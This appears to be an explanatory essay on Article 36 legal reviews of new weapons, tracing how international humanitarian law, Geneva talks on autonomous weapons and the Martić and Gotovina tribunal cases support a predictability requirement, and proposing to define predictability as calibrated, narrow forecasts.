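# How Weapons Review Law Makes Predictability a Testable Requirement

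## What a weapons review is

A weapons review is a legal check that a state makes on a new weapon before its forces use it in war. Government lawyers look at what the weapon does and how the armed forces expect to use it, and decide whether that use would break international law. They can approve the weapon, approve it on conditions or reject it. The duty to conduct a review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so practitioners often call it an "Article 36 review". Most of the rules the lawyers apply belong to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict.

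Few weapons have a treaty of their own. States have banned some, such as chemical and biological weapons, and restricted others, such as landmines. Jevglevskaja points out in *International Law and Weapons Review* that only general, abstract rules apply to the rest. Article 36 requires the state that wants a particular missile or mine to apply these rules to it.

### The terms of Article 36

When a party to the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, the article requires that party to determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, violate the Protocol or any other international rule binding on the party.

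The duty to review weapons falls on states. Jevglevskaja counted 174 parties to the Protocol and 22 states outside it, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. The Protocol does not specify who within a government conducts the review or how.

The four verbs cover a weapon from early research to entry into service, so a state that buys its weapons abroad has the same duty as one that designs them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL, explained how to read the article in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare*, published in 2006 and still the standard reference. The ICRC reads "new" as new to the state concerned. A state must therefore review a weapon when it first buys it, even if other countries have used the design for decades, and must review an old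 weapon after a modification that alters its function. It is harder to say how large a modification has to be to require a review, especially for software that keeps learning.

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". A weapon is usually understood as an instrument for carrying out attacks, meaning acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, adds that some states also count virtual harm, such as disabling a network, which makes certain computer programs weapons. A weapon includes its integral parts. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that a targeting sensor bought as part of a missile system belongs in that system's review. Buchan treats the whole of Israel's Iron Dome as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from detecting an incoming rocket to firing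 the interceptor.

A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's capacity to attack. Buchan includes Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that sift data to propose people and buildings in Gaza as targets. On this view, they qualify because their output feeds the targeting process, even though human analysts vet the proposals and officers make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify. A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or attack by drone swarm, not the tactics of a particular unit on a particular day.

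Not all states review everything on this list. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) records that Germany, when it ratified the Protocol, declared that it would apply the new rules only to conventional weapons.

The reviewer must decide whether a weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". These words cover two kinds of case: poison is always unlawful, while a precise weapon is lawful in itself, although a commander can still use it against civilians. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and does not have to imagine every such abuse, because almost any weapon can be abused.

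The ICRC's guide breaks the assessment into steps:

1. Does a treaty that binds the state, or a customary rule, specifically ban or restrict this weapon?
2. If not, does its expected use comply with the general rules for all weapons, such as the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on those that cause unnecessary suffering?
3. If no existing rule covers the weapon, is it compatible with "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience"? These phrases come from the Martens clause, a provision that treaties on the laws of war have carried since 1899.

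Nearly all the difficulty with autonomous weapons arises at the second step. The general rules depend heavily on context, and commanders normally apply them in the field, case by case. A reviewer has to apply them earlier, as far as the weapon's characteristics and foreseeable effects allow. The guide's example is a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which a force could hardly use against a target in a town without breaking the law. For such a weapon, the reviewer should attach conditions on its use, and the armed forces should write them into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. These conditions provide much of a review's practical value, since weapons are rarely illegal outright.

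The reference to "any other rule" of international law extends the review beyond IHL. Whether the review should cover human rights law is still disputed. Boulanin reports that Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom see value in considering human rights law, because soldiers on a peacekeeping mission may use a military weapon for what amounts to police work.

### States outside the Protocol

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it. It still reviews weapons under Defense Department policy. One reason for any state to do so is that the ban on using unlawful weapons applies whether or not the state has promised to check for them. The ICRC argues that a state that means to honour this ban has to find out which weapons are illegal, so the duty to review arguably rests on every state.

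Lawyers have also asked whether Article 36 has become customary international law, the body of rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The argument that it has rests on the Protocol's very wide membership and on an earlier commitment to examine new weapons, in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Buchan sees two weaknesses in this argument. First, most parties to the Protocol do not appear to carry out reviews, so there is little practice to support a customary rule. Second, when nearly every state has joined a treaty, the conduct of those outside it is especially important as evidence of custom. Only two states outside the Protocol, Israel and the United States, are known to conduct reviews. The United States has expressly said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel calls legal review the best way to ensure that a state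 uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call it an obligation.

Another possible basis for a duty to review weapons is Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect IHL and to ensure respect for it. Buchan accepts that this requires some check before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but the resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It begins only just before fielding, whereas Article 36 applies from the first studies, and it requires checking the weapon against IHL alone. This seems the most defensible position on the present evidence. In practice, the dispute affects how firm the American commitment is more than whether it exists, because a government can rewrite its own policy and decide how much it covers.

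### How many states have a procedure

By 2006, nine states had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a national mechanism for reviewing weapons: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The most recent count that names the states is Jevglevskaja's, which lists at least twenty. She adds Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, where she interviewed the reviewing authorities, and seven more based on official statements: Argentina, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Italy, Mexico and Russia. Buchan still gives "fewer than 20" in 2026, but that figure dates back to a 2019 article.

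The two figures are closer than they look, and the gap depends on how far one trusts a government's own statement that it complies with Article 36. Such a statement, made at a meeting, is weaker evidence than a published regulation like Denmark's. Even if all twenty states count, only eighteen are parties to the Protocol, about one in ten of the states that Article 36 binds. Some of the other parties may rely on reviews by the countries that sell them weapons.

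Outsiders can seldom check how thorough the reviews are, because states usually keep them secret on grounds of national security. Some states are becoming more open. A compendium by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, based on their answers to a questionnaire. In March 2025 the Australian government convened a meeting in Geneva, the third in a series, where officials presented their national practice. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the meeting. Jevglevskaja lists India as sceptical of Article 36 reviews in general, and China and Brazil as doubtful of their usefulness for autonomous weapons.

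### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

The main forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework treaty whose rules are in five protocols, each on a particular category such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The CCW has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

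The parties took up the subject in 2013, when they agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is made up of state delegations despite its name, later took over. It met for ten days in 2026 and on 4 September adopted by consensus a report containing a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. The report is not a treaty and creates no new obligations.

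Its paragraph 25 describes the subject of the talks, lethal autonomous weapon systems. Such a system consists of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". It can identify, select and engage (apply force to) a target, and cause loss of life in doing so, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A human still decides to switch the system on but does not approve the particular strike.

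The Harpy, for example, is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. It searches for emissions from enemy air-defence radars and dives into a radar when it detects one. The last human decision is the launch, and the people who launch it need not know which radar it will strike, when it will strike, or whether it will strike one at all.

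This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses a similar one and treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since the victim sets them off. It also includes the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Militaries today typically use autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene.

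Agreement on paragraph 25 has not settled where a weapon system ends. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari observes that earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" components, which tied each component to the working of the weapon. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a possible target, a separate computer may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire, in combinations that change from hour to hour. If being *capable* of contributing is enough, states might have to review equipment that on its own is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. The GGE's Chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

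The mention of loss of life in the GGE's description matters less for reviewers. Jevglevskaja notes that a device meant only to injure is still a weapon under Article 36, and that it may still kill. A state therefore has to review an autonomous weapon even if it falls outside the GGE's description.

### Review, testing and certification

People often use "review", "testing" and "certification" as if they were interchangeable. They are different activities, and the Harpy can serve to separate them.

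Test and evaluation is engineering work in which a team flies the munition against radars on a range, counts how often it finds them and how often it dives at something else, and compares the results with the specification. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, lists such requirements in US policy. An autonomous weapon must stay within its geographic and operational limits, in line with its commander's intentions, and must break off or seek the operator's input if it cannot. It must also be robust enough to keep the probability and consequences of failure low.

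Legal reviewers use those results to judge whether the munition's expected use would be lawful. A laser built to blind people permanently is illegal however reliably it works. A munition that often misses may still be lawful if it is expected to be used only over open sea, far from any civilian.

In an Article 36 review, the state that wants a weapon also judges it. Boulanin notes that no international body oversees the process and that there are no established standards for conducting it. The review therefore has little in common with certification, in which an authority, such as an aviation regulator, formally states that a product meets a set standard and others can rely on that statement. A favourable review is advice to one government about its own obligations. It gives neighbouring states and civilians living near the front no independently verifiable assurance.

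### Judging a weapon before its use

For most weapons, the lawyer can predict the effects from the weapon's physical properties. Under the ICRC's guide, reviewers begin with a full technical description, the intended targets and the way the weapon causes damage or injury. A bomb's blast radius, for example, is much the same wherever it falls. The reviewer can leave the legal judgment about the target to the commander, who will make it at the time of the attack.

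With an autonomous weapon, some of that judgement happens earlier, because the weapon's sensors, software and target profile (a generalised description of what to attack, such as a type of radar signal) determine in advance what will trigger a strike. The reviewer therefore has to foresee how the weapon will behave in places it has not yet been. The ICRC concludes in its 2026 position paper that a reviewer can do this only if the weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable.

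Test results help, but they may not be enough. Buchan imagines a system that has an excellent record of distinguishing combatants from civilians, but whose developers cannot explain how it does so. Its compliance with the law, he writes, "may be more luck than judgement". The lawyer has to decide before the weapon goes into service, and needs evidence from the engineers of how it will behave in use.

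## The legal rules that make an unpredictable weapon unlawful

Lawyers derive the predictability requirement from the rules on attacks in Additional Protocol I, although no rule in the Protocol uses the word "predictable". A commander has to apply these rules before the outcome of an attack is known. To avoid striking civilians indiscriminately or causing them excessive harm, the commander needs a reasonable idea of what the weapon will do, so the rules cannot be applied to a weapon whose behavior nobody can reasonably anticipate.

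The rules are in two articles of Additional Protocol I: Article 51, which protects civilians from attack, and Article 57, which lists the precautions an attacker must take. The ICRC explains how they apply to autonomous weapons in its position paper, first published in October 2025.

### Directing a weapon and limiting its effects

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which are of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. Subparagraph (a) covers attacks not aimed at a specific military objective. Subparagraph (b) covers attacks using a weapon or method that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and (c) covers attacks using one whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

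To direct a weapon at something, the user needs grounds to believe that the weapon will strike it. Someone who drops a guided bomb chooses the objective and has to foresee how far the bomb may stray. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a target profile, an area and a period, and has to foresee what in that area could match the profile. In the ICRC's example of a weapon set to attack a type of troop carrier, it is an indiscriminate attack to activate the weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike, or without knowing what else could trigger one. On this reading, a commander who activates the weapon without that knowledge breaks the law even if it hits only troop carriers.

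Under subparagraph (c), the user has to foresee how far a weapon's effects will spread in space and time. For an autonomous weapon, this means foreseeing the effects of every strike it might carry out while active.

In both cases the commander or other user must make the forecast before the attack begins, but lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. An autonomous weapon may carry out several strikes, some hours after launch. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that starts when a human activates the weapon, because no human can make the legal judgement after that point. In support, it cites the CCW's amended protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

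Under this reading, a commander activating the weapon must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. The type of target also matters, because an enemy submarine remains a military objective wherever it goes, while a civilian truck borrowed by soldiers is one only while they are using it.

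### Proportionality and precautions

Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Those who plan, decide on or launch an attack must therefore forecast both the harm and the advantage. They must count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to a city's infrastructure.

The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly where or when it will strike, so the number of civilians nearby and the value of the target can vary. The ICRC accepts that a commander can sometimes consider strikes together. If a force sends loitering munitions against several radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system, the commander may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole assault. Strikes that aren't connected in this way must each be justified separately.

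Under Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. They therefore have to foresee whether the target will still be lawful when the weapon strikes, and whether another available weapon would put fewer civilians at risk. The duty lasts until launch and, as far as feasible, until the strike. In the ICRC's view, it may require a commander to choose a weapon that a human can still stop rather than one that can't be stopped.

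Most of these duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, writes that Switzerland objected to this phrase when states negotiated the Protocol, because it could burden junior officers with decisions that belong to their superiors. But most delegations wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat. Jensen reads the phrase to include the people who develop, review and approve a weapon. The commander of an autonomous weapon relies on engineers and reviewers, much as a pilot who bombs through cloud relies on a targeting cell to have checked the target.

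These rules don't require certainty. They refer to harm that "may be expected" and precautions that are "feasible", which the ICRC explains as practicable in the circumstances. An attacker needs to foresee the effects of an attack well enough to apply the rules, and how well depends on what is near the target.

### Unlawful by nature and unlawful in use

Customary law also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The wording of this rule closely follows subparagraphs (b) and (c), but the rule applies to the weapon in general rather than to one attack. According to the ICRC, a weapon satisfies this rule if forces can use it lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. If one imaginable lawful use were enough, the rule would prohibit almost nothing, because even a very inaccurate rocket could be used lawfully against an army alone in a desert.

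A weapon that passes review can still be used unlawfully. The Harpy may be lawful by nature because its operators can expect it to find air-defence radars, but a commander who launches it where a civilian radar could match its target profile still attacks unlawfully. A state must not field a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. For other weapons, the reviewer can set conditions and the commander has to judge each attack.

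Unpredictability can breach either rule. The ICRC considers a weapon itself unlawful if the reviewer cannot establish what it will do in its normal use. If the weapon is predictable in general but the commander cannot tell how it will behave under the conditions of a particular attack, such as fog or a new enemy decoy, using it there would be an indiscriminate attack.

The "normal or expected use" standard limits the review by excluding misuse and settings that nobody plans for. The state can narrow the review further by approving a weapon only for certain targets or surroundings.

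However, the state cannot exclude the ordinary conditions of war. The ICRC notes that hacking, false signals, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous weapons less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Since an enemy will normally try to defeat a weapon, a reviewer should treat such attempts as part of the weapon's normal use. The review also covers "expected" use, so if the armed forces plan to use the weapon in towns, the reviewer has to assess that use even if the manufacturer designed it for open country.

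In 2021, the GGE's Chair circulated a draft that called for "sufficient confidence" about a weapon's effects in its normal or expected uses, without specifying how much confidence is sufficient. *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS)* (2021), a chapter of Jevglevskaja's book, notes that traditional reviews hardly faced the problem of gaining assurance about the accuracy and reliability of complex adaptive systems.

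### Rockets on Zagreb

Judges have also had to assess weapon error after attacks. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a UN court in The Hague, heard two cases in which it mattered how far rockets or shells strayed, though neither case involved autonomous weapons.

Milan Martić was president of a self-declared Serb republic in Croatia. When the Croatian army attacked part of its territory in May 1995, he ordered his forces to fire M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb on two successive days. The rockets killed seven people and injured at least 214.

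The Orkan is an unguided rocket meant mainly for use against soldiers and armoured vehicles. Each rocket fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, which it released 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground, and each bomblet contained 420 pellets with a lethal range of ten metres. The bomblets from one rocket cover about two hectares. Their location depends on where the rocket opens, which is less certain at longer range. At the maximum range of 50 kilometres, the error is about 1,000 metres in any direction. The crews fired at Zagreb from 47 to 51 kilometres away.

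Martić's army named Croatia's Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and Zagreb's airport as its targets. The ministry's complex measured 300 by 400 metres, or 12 hectares, while a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres covers about 314 hectares. If a rocket were equally likely to open anywhere in that circle, about one in 26 would open above the complex. The real odds were probably better, since shots tend to cluster around the point of aim, but most rockets would still have missed. The only named target the rockets hit was the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park.

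The trial judges found that the Orkan could not hit specific targets because of its characteristics and the firing range. They called it an indiscriminate weapon whose use in a densely populated area would cause severe casualties, and considered it irrelevant whether there were military targets in Zagreb. The tribunal sentenced Martić to 35 years in prison for this and many other crimes, according to the press release quoted in *Judgment* (2007).

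The judges relied on the firing range "in this specific instance" and on the density of the city, which are features of the attack, although the term "indiscriminate weapon" suggests that the Orkan was unlawful by nature. Under their reasoning, the same rocket might have been acceptable if fired from closer range at tanks in open country. A reviewer can cite the case to support conditions such as a maximum range or a ban on use near towns, but it does not set a limit on error in metres. The judges found an error of a kilometre too large for central Zagreb and did not have to decide whether 300 metres would also have been too large.

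The Orkan was predictable in the statistical sense. *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), a study of explosive weapons in populated areas by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, titles part of its analysis "An indiscriminate weapon with predictable effects". An artillery expert told the court that a rocket fired from 49 kilometres has a dispersion ellipse of 972 by 1,032 metres. The attack was unlawful because this known spread was far too wide for a city. A weapon's effects must therefore be both predictable and expected to stay within lawful limits.

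In December 2007, the tribunal convicted the commander of the Bosnian Serb corps that had besieged Sarajevo. His forces had regularly used modified air bombs, which they could direct only at a general area. The judges found it impossible to predict where the bombs would strike, and counted that against the weapon.

### The 200-metre standard

The second case, against the Croatian generals Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač, concerned ordinary artillery. In August 1995 Croatian forces retook the Krajina region from the Serbs and shelled four towns, including Knin. According to SENSE's trial report *Shelling Was Indiscriminate*, 600 shells fell on Knin on the first day and 300 on the second. The prosecution argued that the shelling was meant to drive out Serb civilians.

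Because much of the other evidence was ambiguous, the trial judges relied mainly on where the shells had landed. If a shell landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target, they presumed that the gunners had aimed at that target. They treated every impact farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Markač to 18.

Voudouri, in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, reproduces the main passages of the appeal judgment of November 2012, which overturned this standard. The trial judges had heard three estimates of artillery error:

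- Harry Konings gave a range of 18 to 60 metres, based on 155-millimetre guns firing over 14.5 kilometres.
- Marko Rajčić gave 70 to 75 metres for 130-millimetre guns.
- Andrew Leslie considered 400 metres acceptable for a first shot.

Nobody had suggested 200 metres, and the trial judges did not explain how they arrived at it. The Croatian guns had fired from 18 to 27 kilometres away in the cases where the judges established the distance. That is well beyond the range in Konings's example, and accuracy falls with distance. Accuracy also depends on wind and air temperature, and the court had no detailed evidence on either. The Croatian army had also used BM-21 rocket launchers, which are less accurate than guns. Only Leslie gave an error figure for the launchers, and the trial judges had rejected it.

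By Gotovina's count, a 400-metre standard would have left only 13 of the impacts outside the permitted zone. The prosecution replied that 200 metres was already generous, and that some shells had landed 700 to 800 metres from any known target. Most of the appeals judges held that even the most distant impacts left reasonable doubt, because there was no reliable estimate of error and the gunners might have been shooting at military vehicles passing through Knin. The court acquitted both men by three votes to two. Carmel Agius, who dissented, asked how an army accurate enough to hit a moving police car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres. His objection is fair, although a single hit may have been luck.

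The *Gotovina* appeal judgment gives little guidance on how much error a reviewer may accept, but a good deal on how to justify a figure. The majority objected that the number at issue had no demonstrated connection to the guns, the distances or the weather. The judgment does not rule out numerical standards, and a figure from firing trials of the same guns at the same range might have survived. Missing data on accuracy benefits the accused in a criminal trial, but it should count against approval in a weapons review, because there the state has to establish that the weapon is lawful.

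### Whether to prohibit unpredictable weapons expressly

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for new treaty rules on autonomous weapons, including an express prohibition of unpredictable ones. It argues from the rules above that users who cannot understand, predict and explain what a weapon will do cannot direct it or limit its effects, and that using it is "tantamount to blind firing". It considers two technologies especially likely to fail this standard: machine learning that can change how the weapon functions after activation, and complex swarms, whose many interacting machines may behave as a group in ways that nobody programmed. A swarm's behaviour can be forecast only as a probability distribution tied to expected conditions, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis.

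The ICRC supports a new prohibition even if these weapons are already unlawful, because states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules. It argues that a treaty would give developers and users a common understanding of those limits. It also cites earlier weapons treaties. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most of them judged this insufficient and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. They banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them, so nobody had to give up a weapon already in use.

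Several states and scholars reply that existing law is sufficient. The British delegation told the GGE in 2019 that nobody had produced clear empirical evidence that the law was inadequate. It argued that weapons unable to meet the law's standards already cannot be used lawfully and will not be fielded. In the same year Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, said that human control can help forces comply with the law but should not be "an end in itself". He warned against new principles that stigmatise technology which could improve compliance.

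Jensen takes this argument furthest. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to do it, so a machine that did it better would be preferable. He accepts that no state may field a system that cannot meet the requirements, and relies on weapons reviews to prevent this. He also quotes the analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult.

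The evidence in *Gotovina* shows that no weapon is perfectly predictable. Expert estimates of conventional artillery's margin of error ranged from 18 to 400 metres, and the law has never banned artillery for that reason. This weakens part of the ICRC's case. Forecasts for guns and rockets are probability distributions too, so a probabilistic forecast can't in itself make a weapon unlawful. The distribution must be known for the conditions in which forces will use the weapon, and it must stay the same after testing. A system that keeps learning after activation may meet neither condition. A system with fixed software can meet both if it is tested against the targets and surroundings it will encounter, so the argument is much stronger against weapons that change in use than against machine learning in general.

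The catapult comparison also has a weakness, because the person who launches a stone has chosen the target, and the stone lands within seconds even if it may miss. The newer version of the Harpy can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a description that Jensen cites, and its users are uncertain about both what it will target and how far it may miss by. An artillery error figure measures only the miss distance.

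Although the two sides disagree about a treaty, both hold that a weapon nobody can direct is already unlawful. The British assurance that such weapons will not be fielded depends on states reviewing them properly, yet few of the states bound by Article 36 have a known review procedure. This is a good reason to doubt that existing law is sufficient in practice. An express prohibition would end the dispute over whether the rule exists, but national reviewers would still have to apply it. The ICRC would have them ask whether users can predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", but it gives no figure for that degree.

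## What predictability means

The ICRC's test of reasonable certainty does not specify which effects users should be able to predict, or from what information. Engineers started with a different term, reliability. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told a CCW meeting that this and similar terms had traditionally been the standard for judging weapons. He also asked for definitions of "predictability" and "risk", so that delegates could judge whether autonomous weapons are more hazardous than existing ones.

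The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), written for the GGE after a meeting with technical experts, defines predictability as a measure of how a system will perform in a particular circumstance, and reliability as a measure of how often it fails. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes that a failure may itself be predictable, so a system that often fails can still be predictable.

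### Technical and operational predictability

The best-known study of the question is *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). In *Mystery Machines* (2020), its announcement of the study, UNIDIR pointed to "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable.

Holland Michel distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is how far people can foresee a system's outputs from its design and test record. Operational predictability is how far they can foresee its effects at a particular place and time, against an adversary.

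A weapon can be technically predictable even when its effects are not, and vice versa. Suppose the Harpy's seeker classifies a recorded radar signal the same way in a thousand laboratory trials. Its technical predictability is high, but to predict what it will hit, someone launching it over a valley still has to know which radars are there and whether their crews will switch them off. A munition with an erratic seeker, by contrast, has fairly predictable effects over a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships, since it will hit either a warship or the water.

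Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that predictability can change and cannot be measured universally, because it depends partly on the surroundings and partly on how well the people involved understand the system. A predictability figure for a weapon therefore holds for certain users in certain conditions, and may not hold when either changes.

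The ICRC instead defines predictability in a narrow sense, as knowing the process by which a system carries out a task, and in a broad sense, as knowing the outcome. Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense because its environment triggers it. Machine learning can make the process unpredictable as well. The narrow sense differs from technical predictability because, after enough tests, engineers may foresee a neural network's outputs quite well without knowing how it produces them.

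The ICRC notes that limits on a weapon's task, surroundings, operating time and area make the consequences of using it more predictable. A state can therefore improve operational predictability without changing the software.

### The case for a legal standard

In a paper for the *Australian Army Journal*, Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland's law school examines whether predictability could serve as a legal standard. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Liivoja writes that the word began in the GGE as a technical description and became a proposed rule, although delegates have not agreed on the phrase "adequately predictable" and national policies on military AI largely avoid the term.

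Liivoja gives two arguments for the standard. Existing IHL already supports it, and engineers can assess it. Against these the paper sets four difficulties:

- The term is open-ended.
- It is hard to set criteria in advance.
- Armed forces gain from being unpredictable to the enemy.
- Predictability is entangled with reliability, traceability and explainability.

Liivoja concludes that any future instrument should spell out what predictability requires instead of adopting the word as an undefined label.

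Conroy (2024) argues in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* that what counts as predictable enough is probably subjective and will vary with military objectives. She also doubts that a focus on predictability would prevent the worst outcomes, because in some of the most shocking recent cases of harm to civilians, humans planned the attacks in detail and the AI did exactly what they asked.

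Her second point is correct, but only as an objection to treating predictability as the sole requirement. Someone who foresees unlawful harm and goes ahead still breaks the rules on attacks, as Martić did at Zagreb. The predictability requirement covers a different case, in which the user wants to comply with the law but cannot tell whether the weapon's effects will be lawful.

### Predictability as a forecast

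Defining predictability through forecasts makes the term less open-ended. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes a formal approach to AI in general and examines how far people can anticipate indicators such as a system's performance and safety. It argues that predictability should take priority over performance.

Let *C* be the context in which a weapon is used, meaning the targets, environment, duration, area and users. Let *Y* be the outcome, meaning what the weapon strikes and where. A forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes in that context, written P(*Y* | *C*). A good forecast has two properties.

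Predictability depends on calibration and narrowness. Calibration is the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If an engineer gives each of many launches a 90 per cent chance of a hit, about 90 per cent of them should hit. Narrowness is how tightly the forecast concentrates on a few outcomes. A forecast that a munition will land within 50 kilometres is almost always right, but too broad to help anyone choose a target. A forecast that it will hit a particular building is narrow, but worthless if the munition usually hits another.

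By this definition, a weapon is predictable in a context to the extent that its user can make calibrated and narrow forecasts.

A munition that always lands within two metres of a point 40 metres to the left of the aim point is inaccurate but predictable. Because the crew know before firing where it will land, they can aim 40 metres to the right. If the launcher doesn't allow that, they can check what stands at that point and hold their fire if it is a house.

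A second munition, which may land anywhere within 40 metres of the aim point, is more accurate than the first but less predictable. It has no bias to one side, and its average miss is shorter. But the crew would have to check about 5,000 square metres for civilians, 400 times as much as for the first munition. Both areas exclude the blast radius.

### A weapon that hits 95 times in 100

Suppose next that an autonomous weapon hits a proper target in 95 of 100 test launches, and engineers can find no pattern in the five misses. A forecast of 95 per cent success may be well calibrated, although 100 launches leave some doubt about the exact figure. Over a long campaign in similar conditions, the armed forces can expect about one launch in 20 to fail.

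A weapon that hits its target 95 per cent of the time is reliable on average but unpredictable in any single launch. A commander who launches it once knows only that it will probably hit, and nobody can say beforehand what it will strike if it misses. The risk of a miss also grows with repeated use. If each launch is independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 launches is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

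The hit rate also does not show what happens when a munition misses. If 95 of 100 munitions hit their targets, the rate is the same whether the other five fall into the sea or dive at buses. For legal purposes, the forecast has to cover what the munitions do when they miss.

There may be a pattern that nobody has noticed. Here are imaginary results for two weapons with the same overall score:

| | Hits over bare ground | Hits over snow | All hits |
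|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 95 of 100 |
| Weapon B | 80 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 95 of 100 |

Weapon A misses equally often on both surfaces, so the best forecast its users can make is a 95 per cent hit rate on either. Weapon B's users can expect it to hit almost every time over bare ground and three times in four over snow, so the state could approve it for bare ground only. If the testers did not record whether there was snow, they cannot tell B from A. They will forecast 95 per cent for both, which is far too high for B over snow.

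In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) similarly writes that data problems leave real systems liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Spazian and colleagues explain that it may not be legally possible to hold someone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have foreseen. But since all autonomous systems fail, they add, users arguably have grounds to anticipate some harm, even without knowing when or how it will occur. A commander using weapon A, for example, could hardly claim to be surprised that it missed, but could have taken few precautions against that particular miss.

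### Reliability, explainability and traceability

These examples help separate reliability from predictability, which Liivoja describes as entangled. The munition that lands to the left is predictable although it never does its job, so reliability is not necessary for predictability. Weapon A usually does its job, but its users cannot foresee the exceptions, so reliability is not sufficient either.

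Wood partly disagrees in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, arguing that a system must at least be predictable to be called reliable. But Wood also grants that an opaque system, such as a combat dog or a human soldier, can be highly reliable and still always have some potential to act unpredictably. Both statements can be true if the first is about average performance and the second is about a single case.

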